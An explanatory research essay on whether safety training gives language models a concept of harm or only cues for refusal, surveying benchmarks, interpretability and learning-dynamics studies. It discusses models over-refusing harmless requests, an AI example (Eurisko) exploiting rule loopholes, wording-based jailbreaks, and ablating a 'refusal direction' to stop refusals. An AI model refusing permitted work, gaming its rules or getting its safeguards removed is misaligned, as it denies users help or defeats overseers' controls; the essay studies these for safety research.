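# Does safety training teach language models what harm is, or only which requests to refuse?

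## What is the difference between learning what harm is and memorising what to refuse?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, like one for help defrauding a pensioner, and to answer the rest. They do this largely by training the model on many requests paired with the replies they want, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives such replies on its own. But users will type harmful requests that nobody thought to include, and how the model responds to those depends on what it learned from the examples. It may have learned something like the idea of harm, or only what refused requests tend to look like. The second would work just as well on the examples but much worse on other requests.

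### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about poisons, burglary, law and ethics, but has no settled habit of declining requests. Developers then turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, it gets two answers to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In a typical case from *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for a racist tweet, and the model apologises and says it cannot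 help.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, which most companies keep private, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training process for a family of open models. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Of the 2.15 million prompts in the imitation stage of the Instruct version, about 110,000 (5 per cent) came from three safety datasets. Preference training used 260,000 prompts, about 27,000 of them (10 per cent) from the same datasets. Safety training was therefore a small addition to what the model had already learned.

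The layer is thin, but it changes behaviour a lot. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at each stage of training on the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. The base model gave harmful help on 39.0 per cent of them. The Instruct version did so on 3.0 per cent after the imitation stage and 3.9 per cent at the end of all training. The first figure probably makes the base model look safer than it is, since base models often fail to follow a request at all and the judge counted only substantive help as unsafe. The 3.0 per cent also reflects two rounds of imitation, because the developers built the Instruct version on a sibling reasoning model that had its own safety examples.

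Testers usually then look for harmful requests that the model still answers and harmless ones that it refuses, and developers add training examples, called corrective data, to fix these errors. Latif and colleagues used only thirty training prompts to reduce unsafe output from VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, though they leave open how broadly the fix applies.

A refusal example carries little information because the reply is nearly the same apology whatever the user asked. The model only has to determine from the request whether to give that reply. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on a fixed refusal with training on a fixed, fluent but unrelated sentence and on safety replies written for each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning any other fixed sentence. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues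 at OpenAI (2025) make the related criticism that refusal training focuses on when to refuse and teaches little about what would make an answer unsafe.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse three requests: how to build a pipe bomb, how to poison a neighbour's dog and how to hack into an ex-partner's email. The developer also trains it to answer three others, about baking bread, house-training a puppy and setting up an email account. The model could fit all six examples by learning to refuse whenever the answer would help somebody do damage, or by learning to refuse whenever the request mentions bombs, poison or hacking. If it learned the second rule, it would refuse a user whose dog had just eaten a bar of chocolate and who asked how much would poison it. It would also answer a user who asked how to get a confused grandmother to sign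 over her house.

The rule about damage stands for the harm concept hypothesis. A harm concept is an internal feature that tracks whether a request would cause harm, whatever its topic or wording, and that can make the model refuse. The rule about words stands for lookup, which means refusing a request because it resembles trained cases in topic, form or vocabulary, whether or not it is harmful. Lookup doesn't require a literal list, because training on one request also shifts a model's answers to similar ones.

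Performance on the training examples cannot show whether a model has learned what harm is or memorised what to refuse. Let H(x) be 1 if answering request x would cause harm and 0 otherwise, and let L(x) be 1 if x resembles the refused training cases and 0 otherwise. H(x) = L(x) on every training request, and training measures error only on those requests, so a model that computes L gets the same score as one that computes H. Outside the training data, H and L differ in two ways. If H is 1 and L is 0, a model that computes L helps with something harmful. If H is 0 and L is 1, it refuses a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

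Descriptions of safety training often assume the harm concept hypothesis, that models learn what harm is, without arguing for it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), for example, says that models acquire refusal mechanisms by which they identify a request as harmful and then refuse it. But a refusal alone doesn't show that the model identified the request as harmful.

A case from Yuan and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer the earlier steps from behaviour. They gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, two versions of a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance. Both sought the same information, but the model fully answered the technical version and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the mixture. This looks like lookup, because only the wording changed. A model that understands harm could also have responded this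 way if it took the blunter wording as a sign of bad intent, which it was trained to judge. One pair of prompts is not enough to show which explanation is right.

The two hypotheses are also harder to separate than the toy example suggests, because whether two requests resemble each other depends on which features one compares. If a model's own measure of similarity placed all harmful requests close together and all harmless ones far away, refusing by resemblance would be equivalent to having a concept of harm. Even a model that only refuses requests loosely similar to memorised examples can behave as if it had such a concept on most of what users ask. It is therefore more useful to ask how far refusals extend beyond the training examples, and which differences between requests change whether the model refuses.

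We should not expect harm to explain every refusal, because models refuse some requests as a matter of company policy. Mazeika and colleagues built their list of harmful behaviours from the usage policies of four AI companies. Xie and colleagues note that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but lawful in the United States. Of the more than 50 models they tested, only Gemini-1.5-flash consistently refused to give legal advice. A model could not work out from even an excellent understanding of harm that its developer wants it to refuse such requests. It has to memorise rules like this, and memorising is a fault only when it replaces a judgement about harm.

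### What follows for fixing models

Which hypothesis is true matters most to someone repairing a model. Suppose a developer discovers that the model helps with frauds on the elderly and adds a few hundred corrective examples. If the model works by lookup, it will now refuse requests that resemble those examples, but it may still help with frauds on new immigrants, or with the original fraud presented as a screenplay. Each fix covers only similar requests, and there is no obvious limit to the variety of possible requests. If the model has a harm concept that drives its refusals, the same examples can correct what the concept counts as harmful, or strengthen its effect on refusal. A finite number of corrections could then be enough for cases that nobody has seen.

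An older argument in AI safety is that piecemeal fixes will keep failing. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, describes an AI whose goal is to maximise human happiness. As it grows more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for administering heroin, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the list of prohibited substances, it considers inventing one that isn't listed. When they rule out forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, and later to pay humans to do it.

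Suppose a system's preferences lead it to an option that people find unacceptable, so its programmers add a penalty that excludes that option. Once the system has more options to choose from, it settles on the one most like the original that doesn't trigger the penalty. Whatever made the original option score highly is usually true of similar options too, and the penalty covers only those the programmers managed to describe.

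According to the article, this applies only when the system is searching for options that meet some criterion, the domain is too rich for anyone to list all the relevant neighbours, and the designers lack an exact statement of what they value. A ban on the centre square works in noughts and crosses because one can check every other square. But "poisonous", though a single word for a human, covers a very complicated region in the space of possible molecules, so a handful of labelled examples is unlikely to specify it.

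At least one real case fits this pattern. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes Douglas Lenat's account of Eurisko, a program Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko's heuristics led to fleets that used warships as fuel tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow the swap down. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, and one of the new designs had a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not slow the fleet.

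The argument applies only indirectly to refusals, because users, rather than the chat model, search for another way to do the harm. They reword a request when the first attempt fails, or run programs that automate the rewording; Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 such attack methods. If the model works by lookup, the result is much the same, since the wording that gets through is likely to be close to the one that training blocked. The researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in a comment under the Arbital article. He took the story as a good reason not to build systems that maximise something minus a list of exceptions, and thought sensible designers would not try.

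In Armstrong's post, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner adds the rule "don't break white vases". It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the owner adds more rules. Armstrong considers whether the robot could treat these rules as examples and work out what general behaviour they are meant to prevent, instead of obeying each one to the letter. Whether it would arrive at "don't break vases" depends on what kind of rule its learning method tends to produce. One commenter argued that neural networks tend towards the simplest rule that fits, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simple one.

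Whether a language model learns to refuse harm or only certain topics probably depends mainly on what it learned in pretraining. If pretraining has already given it an internal feature that tracks harm, tying refusal to that feature may be a very small change, smaller than memorising a hundred separate topics. This may hold even though "mentions a bomb" looks like a far simpler rule than "would cause harm" from the outside. If pretraining has left no such feature, or only a weak one, words and topics are easier to learn.

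### Having the concept and using it

The original question has two parts: whether the model represents harm at all, and whether its refusals depend on that representation. A model could represent harm and still refuse only requests that resemble the ones it was trained to refuse.

Three outcomes are possible. The model may have no harm concept, in which case its refusals can rest only on lookup. It may have a harm concept that drives refusal, and this is what developers hope for. Or a harm concept may exist inside the model while narrower cues, such as vocabulary or a familiar style of request, drive its refusals. (By the strict definition a harm concept must be able to drive refusal. Here it has that ability, and training has left it mostly idle.)

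The last outcome is unsurprising, because pretraining text contains a lot about what hurts people and why, while the later examples reward a model for refusing the right requests, however it identifies them. A model that has the concept of harm but doesn't use it to decide what to refuse would behave much like one without the concept, since both would miss unfamiliar harms and refuse innocent requests that sound bad. The first model needs a better link between the concept and refusal, while the second needs to learn the concept. Telling them apart requires examining the model's internals.

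### Reading and changing what goes on inside

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation h, for each token. In a mid-sized model, this list has several thousand numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction, r, is a line in this space along which some property of the input varies. Researchers have found directions for many properties, including sentiment, language and topic.

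Researchers usually find such a direction by taking the difference in means. They run the model on two sets of inputs, average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. For example, in two dimensions, if harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). Scaling it to length 1 gives r = (1, 0). The second component is zero because it has the same average in both sets.

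Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation while the model is running, which gives h + a r, where a sets the strength. With h = (3, 4) and a = 2, steering along (1, 0) produces (5, 4). Ablation removes something to see what stops working, and for a direction it means subtracting the part of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − (h · r) r

Here h · r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and r has length 1. For h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so ablation subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4). This removes any information the first number carried to later layers and leaves the second number unchanged.

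In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied these tools to 13 open chat models. They averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction for every layer and each token position after the instruction, and kept the candidate that worked best. Ablating it at every layer largely stopped refusals, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. These effects show that the direction controls refusal, but it may not represent harm. The harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused, and they came from different collections than the harmless ones, so the direction could reflect harm, the coming refusal, the topic, the style of the collection or a mixture of these.

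A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to test what they encode, for instance whether a request is harmful. If it succeeds on requests it has not seen, the information is present in some form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give three reasons not to conclude more than that. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with harm, such as the word "bomb". Later layers may never use the information. And a sufficiently flexible probe can find patterns in noise, so they recommend using simple probes and counting only the margin by which a probe beats a second one trained on random labels. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already warned that, because researchers train the probe after the model, the probe's success shows a correlation but does not establish what the model's own predictions rely on.

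Testing whether behaviour depends on a property requires intervening on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the method of removing a property from the activations and measuring how the model's performance on its main task changes. If ablating a direction in the activations makes refusals collapse, something along that direction was contributing to them. If refusals continue, the result is less conclusive. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. Steering, which pushes activations along a direction, can also mislead, because one push can disturb several features at once and produce the expected behaviour for an unexpected reason.

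### Tests that separate the outcomes

Researchers use four behavioural tests and one family of internal tests. The table shows the results we would expect if a model had fully learned what harm is, and if it had only memorised what to refuse, though real models may well fall between the two.

| Test | No harm concept | Harm concept drives refusal | Harm concept exists, narrower cues drive refusal |
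|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out kinds of harm | Refusals fade away from the trained topics | Refusals carry over | Refusals fade, while internal readings still mark the requests as harmful |
| Unfamiliar forms | Refusals drop when wording, language or task changes | Refusals hold wherever the model understands the request | Refusals drop, while internal readings hold |
| Matched pairs | Both requests get the same treatment | The model refuses only the harmful one | Same treatment for both, with different internal readings |
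| Over-refusal | Common where harmless requests share words with refused ones | Rare | Common, with internal readings that mark the requests as harmless |
| Interventions on activations | No single direction follows harm across topics | Changing the harm reading changes refusals | Changing the cues shifts refusals far more than changing the harm reading |

A held-out kind of harm is a category of harmful request that the researcher leaves out of training and uses only for testing. For example, a researcher might remove every example about fraud, train the model on the rest and then ask it for help with a fraud. This test is sound in principle but hard to carry out, because fraud shares words and situations with theft and hacking, so a model that had only memorised what to refuse could still pass if its list were broad enough. Outsiders who test a commercial model also cannot know what its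 developer left out.

Tests with unfamiliar forms express the same harmful request in a different way, for example by translating it, putting it in cipher or burying it in a longer task. A model can appear to pass such a test because it didn't understand the request. If it cannot read the cipher, its answer will be useless, and Xie and colleagues score any answer as a refusal if it contains nothing that helps with the request.

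Matched pairs come closest to testing the distinction. Each pair has two requests with the same topic and form, only one of which would cause harm, such as "How do I get into my house without a key?" and "How do I get into my neighbour's house without a key while he is away?" *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts a question about shooting someone with one about where to shoot a good photo. This pair is looser because the questions share little besides the verb, and a model could get both right from topic alone.

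Loose pairs of that sort are still useful for measuring over-refusal, because they test whether an alarming word is enough to trigger a refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) extends the idea to requests for help getting round unjust or absurd rules. These requests do involve breaking a rule, rather than just containing an alarming word, but they may be harmless. A model that refuses them could be responding to rule-breaking rather than to harm.

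Interventions are the only test in the table that bears directly on what refusals depend on, but they need the right inputs. If a model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, researchers can't tell whether a direction in its activations represents harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues therefore also collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless ones it had refused. Because harm and refusal don't coincide in these cases, researchers can see which of them the activations follow.

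### The benchmarks

Four collections of test prompts recur in this research. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, contains 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of them involving images, and measures how often an attack gets a model to carry them out. StrongREJECT, by Souly and colleagues (2024), scores how useful an answer would be to someone with a harmful purpose, so a model that complies but writes nonsense scores low. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, and 20 variants of each request, including slang, misspellings, ciphers and translations. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming homonyms or figures of speech.

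Scores on refusal tests depend on how answers are graded. Arditi and colleagues used two measures. One searched answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the other used a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. An answer that apologises and then helps with a harmful request anyway can pass the first measure and fail the second.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. When Xie and colleagues sorted ten earlier test sets into their 44 categories, they found that fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily represented, while self-harm appeared about a third as often. If training data are similarly skewed, these test sets mostly contain requests that resemble training examples, which is where lookup works best. Developers try to keep test items out of training data. Ettinger and colleagues removed training items that matched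 at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, but a paraphrase of the same request can pass that filter. We would therefore expect a low unsafe rate on a standard benchmark from a model that has learned what harm is, but also from one that has only memorised similar requests.

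## How does a refusal learned on one request spread to others?

Training a language model to refuse one request also changes its answers to others, because the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) produce all of its answers. The change may be large for one request and too small to notice for another. A refusal could spread to new kinds of harm, or only to harmless questions that sound bad, depending on which requests' answers change together.

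### What one training step does to other answers

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) gives a formula for how training a language model on one example changes its responses to others. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), introduces the idea with a small network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 raises the probability of the answer "4" for that picture and also for a picture of a 9, which looks similar. The step barely changes the network's answer for a 0.

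For a language model, let x be the request in the training step, y the reply that the step teaches, and x′ any other request. The model's answer to x′ then changes by approximately

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y)

The left side lists the change in log-probability for each token that could begin the model's answer to x′. On the right, η is the learning rate, which sets the step size.

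G(x, y) is the error on the training request, which is the model's current probabilities minus the target. The target is 1 for the first token of the training reply and 0 for every other token. If that first token is "Sorry" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, its entry in G is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, and the minus sign at the front of the formula turns this into an upward push on the token's probability. Once the model refuses x with near certainty, G is close to zero, so more training on x changes the model very little.

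K(x′, x) determines how strongly training on one request affects the model's scores on another. These scores, z, are the raw values the model gives each token before it computes probabilities. The gradient ∇z records how much each score would change if each weight changed slightly, and K multiplies the gradients for the two requests: K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ. K is large when the same weights control the scores on both requests and near zero when different weights do. It is called the empirical neural tangent kernel, and it can be thought of as a measure of how similar two requests are in terms of the weights the model uses for them.

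A(x′) keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 by subtracting the average push, weighted by the model's current probabilities, from the push on each token.

The formula follows from two steps. Training on x moves the weights by −η times the gradient of the error on x. If that movement is small, the scores on x′ change by approximately their own gradient times the movement, which is why K contains a product of gradients. The formula omits terms that shrink with the square of η.

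A training run has thousands of such steps, so it matters whether K stays the same between steps. In the digit experiments, the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable for most of training, and the small effects added up. If refusals work the same way, repeated training on harmful requests will keep pushing the same neighbouring requests towards refusal.

### A worked example

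A model small enough to work by hand shows how this mechanism can produce either lookup or something like a concept of harm. It represents each request with numerical features for harm, form and topic. Harm is s if the request would cause harm and 0 if it wouldn't. Form is 1 for a question about how much of something it takes, and topic is 1 for a question about poisoning dogs; each is 0 otherwise. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a refusal score. The gradient of that score is the list of features, so K(x′, x) is the dot product of the two requests' features.

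Suppose every weight starts at zero and the model is trained to refuse someone who asks how much antifreeze it takes to poison a neighbour's dog. This request has features (s, 1, 1), and a step of size 1 adds them to the weights, which become (s, 1, 1). The model has never seen the fraud on the confused grandmother or the worried owner's question about how much chocolate would poison a dog. The fraud is harmful but has a different form and topic, so its features are (s, 0, 0) and its refusal score is s × s = s². The owner's question is harmless but has the same form and topic, so its features are (0, 1, 1) and its score is 1 + 1 = 2.

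The worried owner scores 2 whether s is 1 or 2. The fraud scores 1 when s = 1, which makes the model look as if it works by lookup, and 4 when s = 2, which makes it look as if it has a concept of harm. The two requests tie when s is the square root of 2, about 1.4. Repeating the training example doesn't change which request scores higher, because each repetition multiplies both scores by the same factor.

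Suppose the developer now adds an equal step towards answering the dog owner. This subtracts (0, 1, 1) from the weights and leaves (s, 0, 0), so only the harm feature counts.

| Request | Features | Score after the refusal step | Score after also answering the lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a neighbour's dog (trained) | (s, 1, 1) | s² + 2 | s² |
| Defrauding a grandmother (unseen) | (s, 0, 0) | s² | s² |
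| Dog that ate chocolate (lookalike) | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 |

The correction works even when s is small, but it makes the model refuse the original poisoning request less firmly, because form and topic had contributed to that refusal too. The result also depends on the harmless example used. A question about the capital of France shares none of these features, so training the model to answer it leaves the weights on form and topic unchanged. A question about how much flour a loaf takes shares only the form, and training on it would lower the dog owner's score from 2 to 1.

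Similarly, a broad training set favours harm only if harm is the main thing its refused examples have in common. Suppose the developer trains refusal on ten harmful requests that differ in topic but share a form. The weights are then 10s for harm, 10 for form and 1 for each topic. With s = 1, an unseen harm in a new form scores 10, still slightly below a harmless lookalike at 11. If the ten requests also differ in form, the lookalike's score falls to 2, while the unseen harm still scores 10.

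The same training rule can produce either a lookup of which requests to refuse or a concept of harm, and which one a model learns depends partly on the kind of similarity it uses to compare requests. Kim and Kim draw a related distinction between a prompt's meaning and its surface wording to explain why training on reasons alone lowers false refusals.

Nobody chooses s in a real model, but experiments outside safety suggest what it depends on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on artificial data with two features. One feature indicated the right answer 90 per cent of the time. The other was less reliable but larger, which made it easier for the networks to extract. When the difference in size was great enough, the networks relied more on the less reliable feature. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) similarly reports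 that image generators learned colour faster when the colours in their training images differed more.

Hermann and colleagues found little of this bias toward large features in fully trained linear models, so the worked example describes the first steps of training better than the end. In networks with nonlinear layers, which include all language models, the bias persisted and was stronger in deeper networks.

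How often a feature occurs can have the same effect. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed data in which most examples share a misleading cue, such as photographs in which 95 per cent of waterbirds appear in front of water. They showed that even linear networks learn the common cue faster and still rely on it when training ends. A safety dataset would have the same structure if most of its harmful requests shared a vocabulary that the harmless ones lacked.

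The example also holds the features fixed, but training can change them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights keeps fine-tuning close to this linear model. Without such a penalty, fine-tuning is not guaranteed to stay close, and K has to be measured.

### How similar harmful requests and lookalikes are to a model

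Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three base models on 20,000 everyday requests with helpful replies, taken from the public Alpaca dataset, and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90 per cent of harmful test prompts, but the models also refused more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded toxic.

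Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Lu and colleagues tracked the probability that a model would refuse individual prompts during training. This probability rose and dipped at the same times for a question about the process for "terminating people I don't like" and one about how to eliminate jobs at a company. Even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms, it reached about 10 per cent in the earlier part of training, though the model kept answering.

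Lu and colleagues then estimated K among 25 toxic prompts and 25 toxic-sounding but harmless ones from XSTest, plus 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. The full calculation is too large for a model with billions of weights, so they looked only at the first token of the answer, kept the few tokens that the model scored highest, and used only some of the weights. Similarity between the toxic and the toxic-sounding prompts was high from the start and stayed roughly level throughout. Safety training had apparently not created the confusion, and it did not remove it. They conclude that the models had acquired it in pretraining.

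This fits the worked example with a small s, but there are reasons for caution. XSTest's harmless prompts were chosen to be confusable, so these 25 are a hard case. Lu and colleagues also reduced K, a large table of numbers, to its overall size. That size measures how far training on one prompt moves the answer to another, but not whether the answer moves towards refusal. The toxic-sounding prompts were also more similar to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to one another, so part of their high score may arise only because training on almost anything moves the answers to them.

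In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how training on harmful requests affects lookalikes, the harmless requests that resemble them. For each lookalike, they computed the training step that would teach Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse it and the step that would teach the model to answer it. The steps that teach the model to refuse harmful requests were more similar to the refusing step than to the answering step, so training on harmful requests tends to make the model more likely to refuse lookalikes. Some of that similarity would arise for any request, because the refusals being taught are nearly the same apology. A second comparison avoids this problem by looking only at steps that teach helpful replies. Steps for answering lookalikes were more similar to the harmful-request steps than steps for answering ordinary requests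 were. Chen and colleagues present this link between harmful requests and lookalikes as sufficient to produce over-refusal, but leave open whether it is the only cause.

If a model refuses harmless requests because it represents them much like harmful ones, making those representations less similar should help. Lu and colleagues added a stage before ordinary safety training, called contrastive refinement, which doesn't teach the model to refuse anything. It uses 500 toxic prompts and the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that sound toxic, and trains the model to make its activations at a middle layer more similar within each group and less similar between groups.

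After refinement, K between the two groups and over-refusal were both substantially lower. On OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that a program built around toxic words, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 answered 34 per cent after ordinary safety training and 71 per cent after refinement, while its safety score slipped from 95 to 94 per cent. Adding the XSTest prompts to the safety training data instead raised the share answered to 53 per cent. Refinement made the model's general answers somewhat worse, since a judge model preferred them to the unrefined model's only 45.8 per cent of the time.

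The gain on OR-Bench is more informative than the fall in K, because Lu and colleagues measured K on prompts from XSTest, and refinement had trained the model on all of XSTest's harmless lookalikes. Their proof that separating activations must lower K has a gap, because it shows that two quantities both lie below a third, which doesn't establish that one of them lies below the other. The experiment still supports the similarity account, since changing how the model groups requests changed how far the same refusal training spread.

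### Refusal triggers

The worked example suggests a direct test, which is to remove the harm from a harmful training request, keep everything else, and see whether the model refuses what remains. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They used a Llama 3 model that had already been modified to stop refusing, so that nearly all its refusals would come from the training they gave it.

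The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request to keep those events and remove the harm. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. To check that nothing harmful was left, they gave each rewritten request to GPT-4o and repeated both steps if it declined to answer. They call the resulting requests refusal triggers.

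The model refused 3.63 per cent of the triggers before safety training and all of them after training on the harmful requests alone. When Xue and colleagues added harmless requests and gave them four-fifths of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.37 per cent of the triggers.

GPT-4o then reworded the triggers in three stages. The mildest rewording kept every object and action, the next could drop one, and the last could drop any number, which turned the filing cabinet request into a vague one about safely obtaining documents from an office. In the model trained with some harmless data, refusals fell to 70.56, 64.26 and 45.38 per cent. Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, but removing content did. Refusal therefore depended on what the request was about rather than its exact words, and it still had little to do with harm.

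The model trained only on harmful requests refused 96.39 per cent of even the vaguest versions. This result is less informative because, when every training example ends in a refusal, the model can fit them all by refusing everything.

Xue and colleagues next compared two sets of harmless training data for the same model. One had about 22,000 general requests from Alpaca, and the other had 248 examples built from the triggers, with helpful answers. The table gives percentages. HEx-PHI is another set of harmful requests, and Koala is a set of ordinary user questions.

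| Test | Before safety training | With about 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Koala questions refused | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Hard OR-Bench lookalikes refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| SORRY-Bench harmful requests not refused | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| JailbreakBench harmful requests not refused | 80 | 0 | 3 |
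| HEx-PHI harmful requests not refused | 84.55 | 0 | 2.12 |

The matched examples did far better with about a ninetieth of the data. However, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse rose by 2 to 7 percentage points, as expected from the worked example. The model also still wrongly refused most of the hard lookalikes, over three times as many as before safety training.

The maths result is the most striking and the hardest to explain by topic, because a sum about apples has nothing in common with burgling an office or with the 248 examples about filing cabinets and the like. Xue and colleagues point to ambiguous technical words such as "inject" and "drop", which might account for the database questions but hardly for school maths. More likely, the model trained on Alpaca learned to recognise Alpaca's style. If all the requests it should answer come from one collection,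 it can refuse by default and answer only requests that read like that collection. Matched examples prevent this because the requests to answer read like the ones to refuse. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the fact that the maths effect depended on the training method. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the same generic data, the model refused no maths problems but still refused 98.48 per cent of the hard lookalikes. The lookalikes are therefore better evidence that refusals spread to similar requests.

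In a further experiment that varied similarity more directly, Xue and colleagues built the harmless training data from the reworded triggers instead of the originals. Refusals of Koala questions rose from 21.11 per cent to 54.56 per cent with the mildly altered triggers (one element dropped) and 60.34 per cent with the vaguest. The share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 7.95 per cent to 3.46 and 4.23 per cent respectively. Harmless examples seem to limit refusals only if they closely resemble the harmful ones, and the closer the resemblance, the more they also weaken refusals that the developer wants.

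*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports the same trade-off from the opposite direction. It ranked the training examples of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by their estimated influence on refusals, then rewrote the replies in the most influential ones to favour refusal. The model then refused more often on several benchmarks of harmful prompts, but did noticeably worse on XSTest's harmless prompts.

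### Does counting keywords weaken the result?

Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases, a crude measure that other researchers have checked against human judgement. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a keyword list with two people's labels for 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the list marked as refusals, 93.0 per cent were refusals, but it found only 53 of the 94 real ones. Most of the refusals it missed were indirect. Keyword matching did better on answers to XSTest prompts, where it agreed with human labels 90.0 per cent of the time, compared with 96.3 per cent for a trained classifier (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026).

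Keyword counts therefore tend to miss real refusals more often than they flag false ones. This makes over-refusal look smaller than it is and harmful compliance look larger, since an indirect refusal of a harmful request is counted as compliance. Counting errors could not produce the 95.75 per cent refusal rate for school maths, because correct answers to maths problems would not normally contain an apology. Missed refusals could in principle explain the 0.99 per cent rate, but only if the model declined nearly every problem in words unlike the refusals it was trained on, which is hard to believe.

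*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that string matching works for detecting refusals when they follow a template. Fine-tuned models usually produce such refusals, but base models often don't. Using a guard model instead would be worse for catching refusals of harmless questions, because these refusals are safe text and the guard model would label them "safe".

The smaller differences are more vulnerable to measurement error. Some of the rise from 1.36 to 7.95 per cent on SORRY-Bench could be indirect refusals, if training on matched examples taught the model to steer a harmful request towards its lawful version instead of apologising. The true rise could instead be larger, if some answers apologise and then help. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures may miss such distinctions.

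This objection is weaker against contrastive refinement. Lu and colleagues scored the smallest of their three models separately with a keyword filter, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. With each judge, refinement did better than ordinary safety training on all five collections of harmless prompts.

### Over-refusal as evidence of what a model learned

Over-refusal shows that features other than harm can trigger a refusal, but it is weak evidence of how much weight harm itself has, and it doesn't prove that a model has no concept of harm. In the worked example, suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 1. With s = 2, the fraud on the grandmother scores 4 and the dog owner's request scores 2, so the model refuses both. Harm is the strongest influence on its decision, but it still over-refuses because form and topic alone are enough to exceed the threshold. If the threshold were 3, the model would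 refuse only the fraud, with no change to its weights.

Some over-refusal may also be reasonable caution. A model that can't reliably classify a question about opening someone's filing cabinet might refuse because helping with a harmful request would be worse than refusing an innocent one. Caution doesn't justify refusing a sum about apples. The Llama 3 model trained with generic data refused such a sum, and it also refused all but 1.36 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests and every request in the other two harmful sets. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have picked it as the best of the three versions, although its refusals barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

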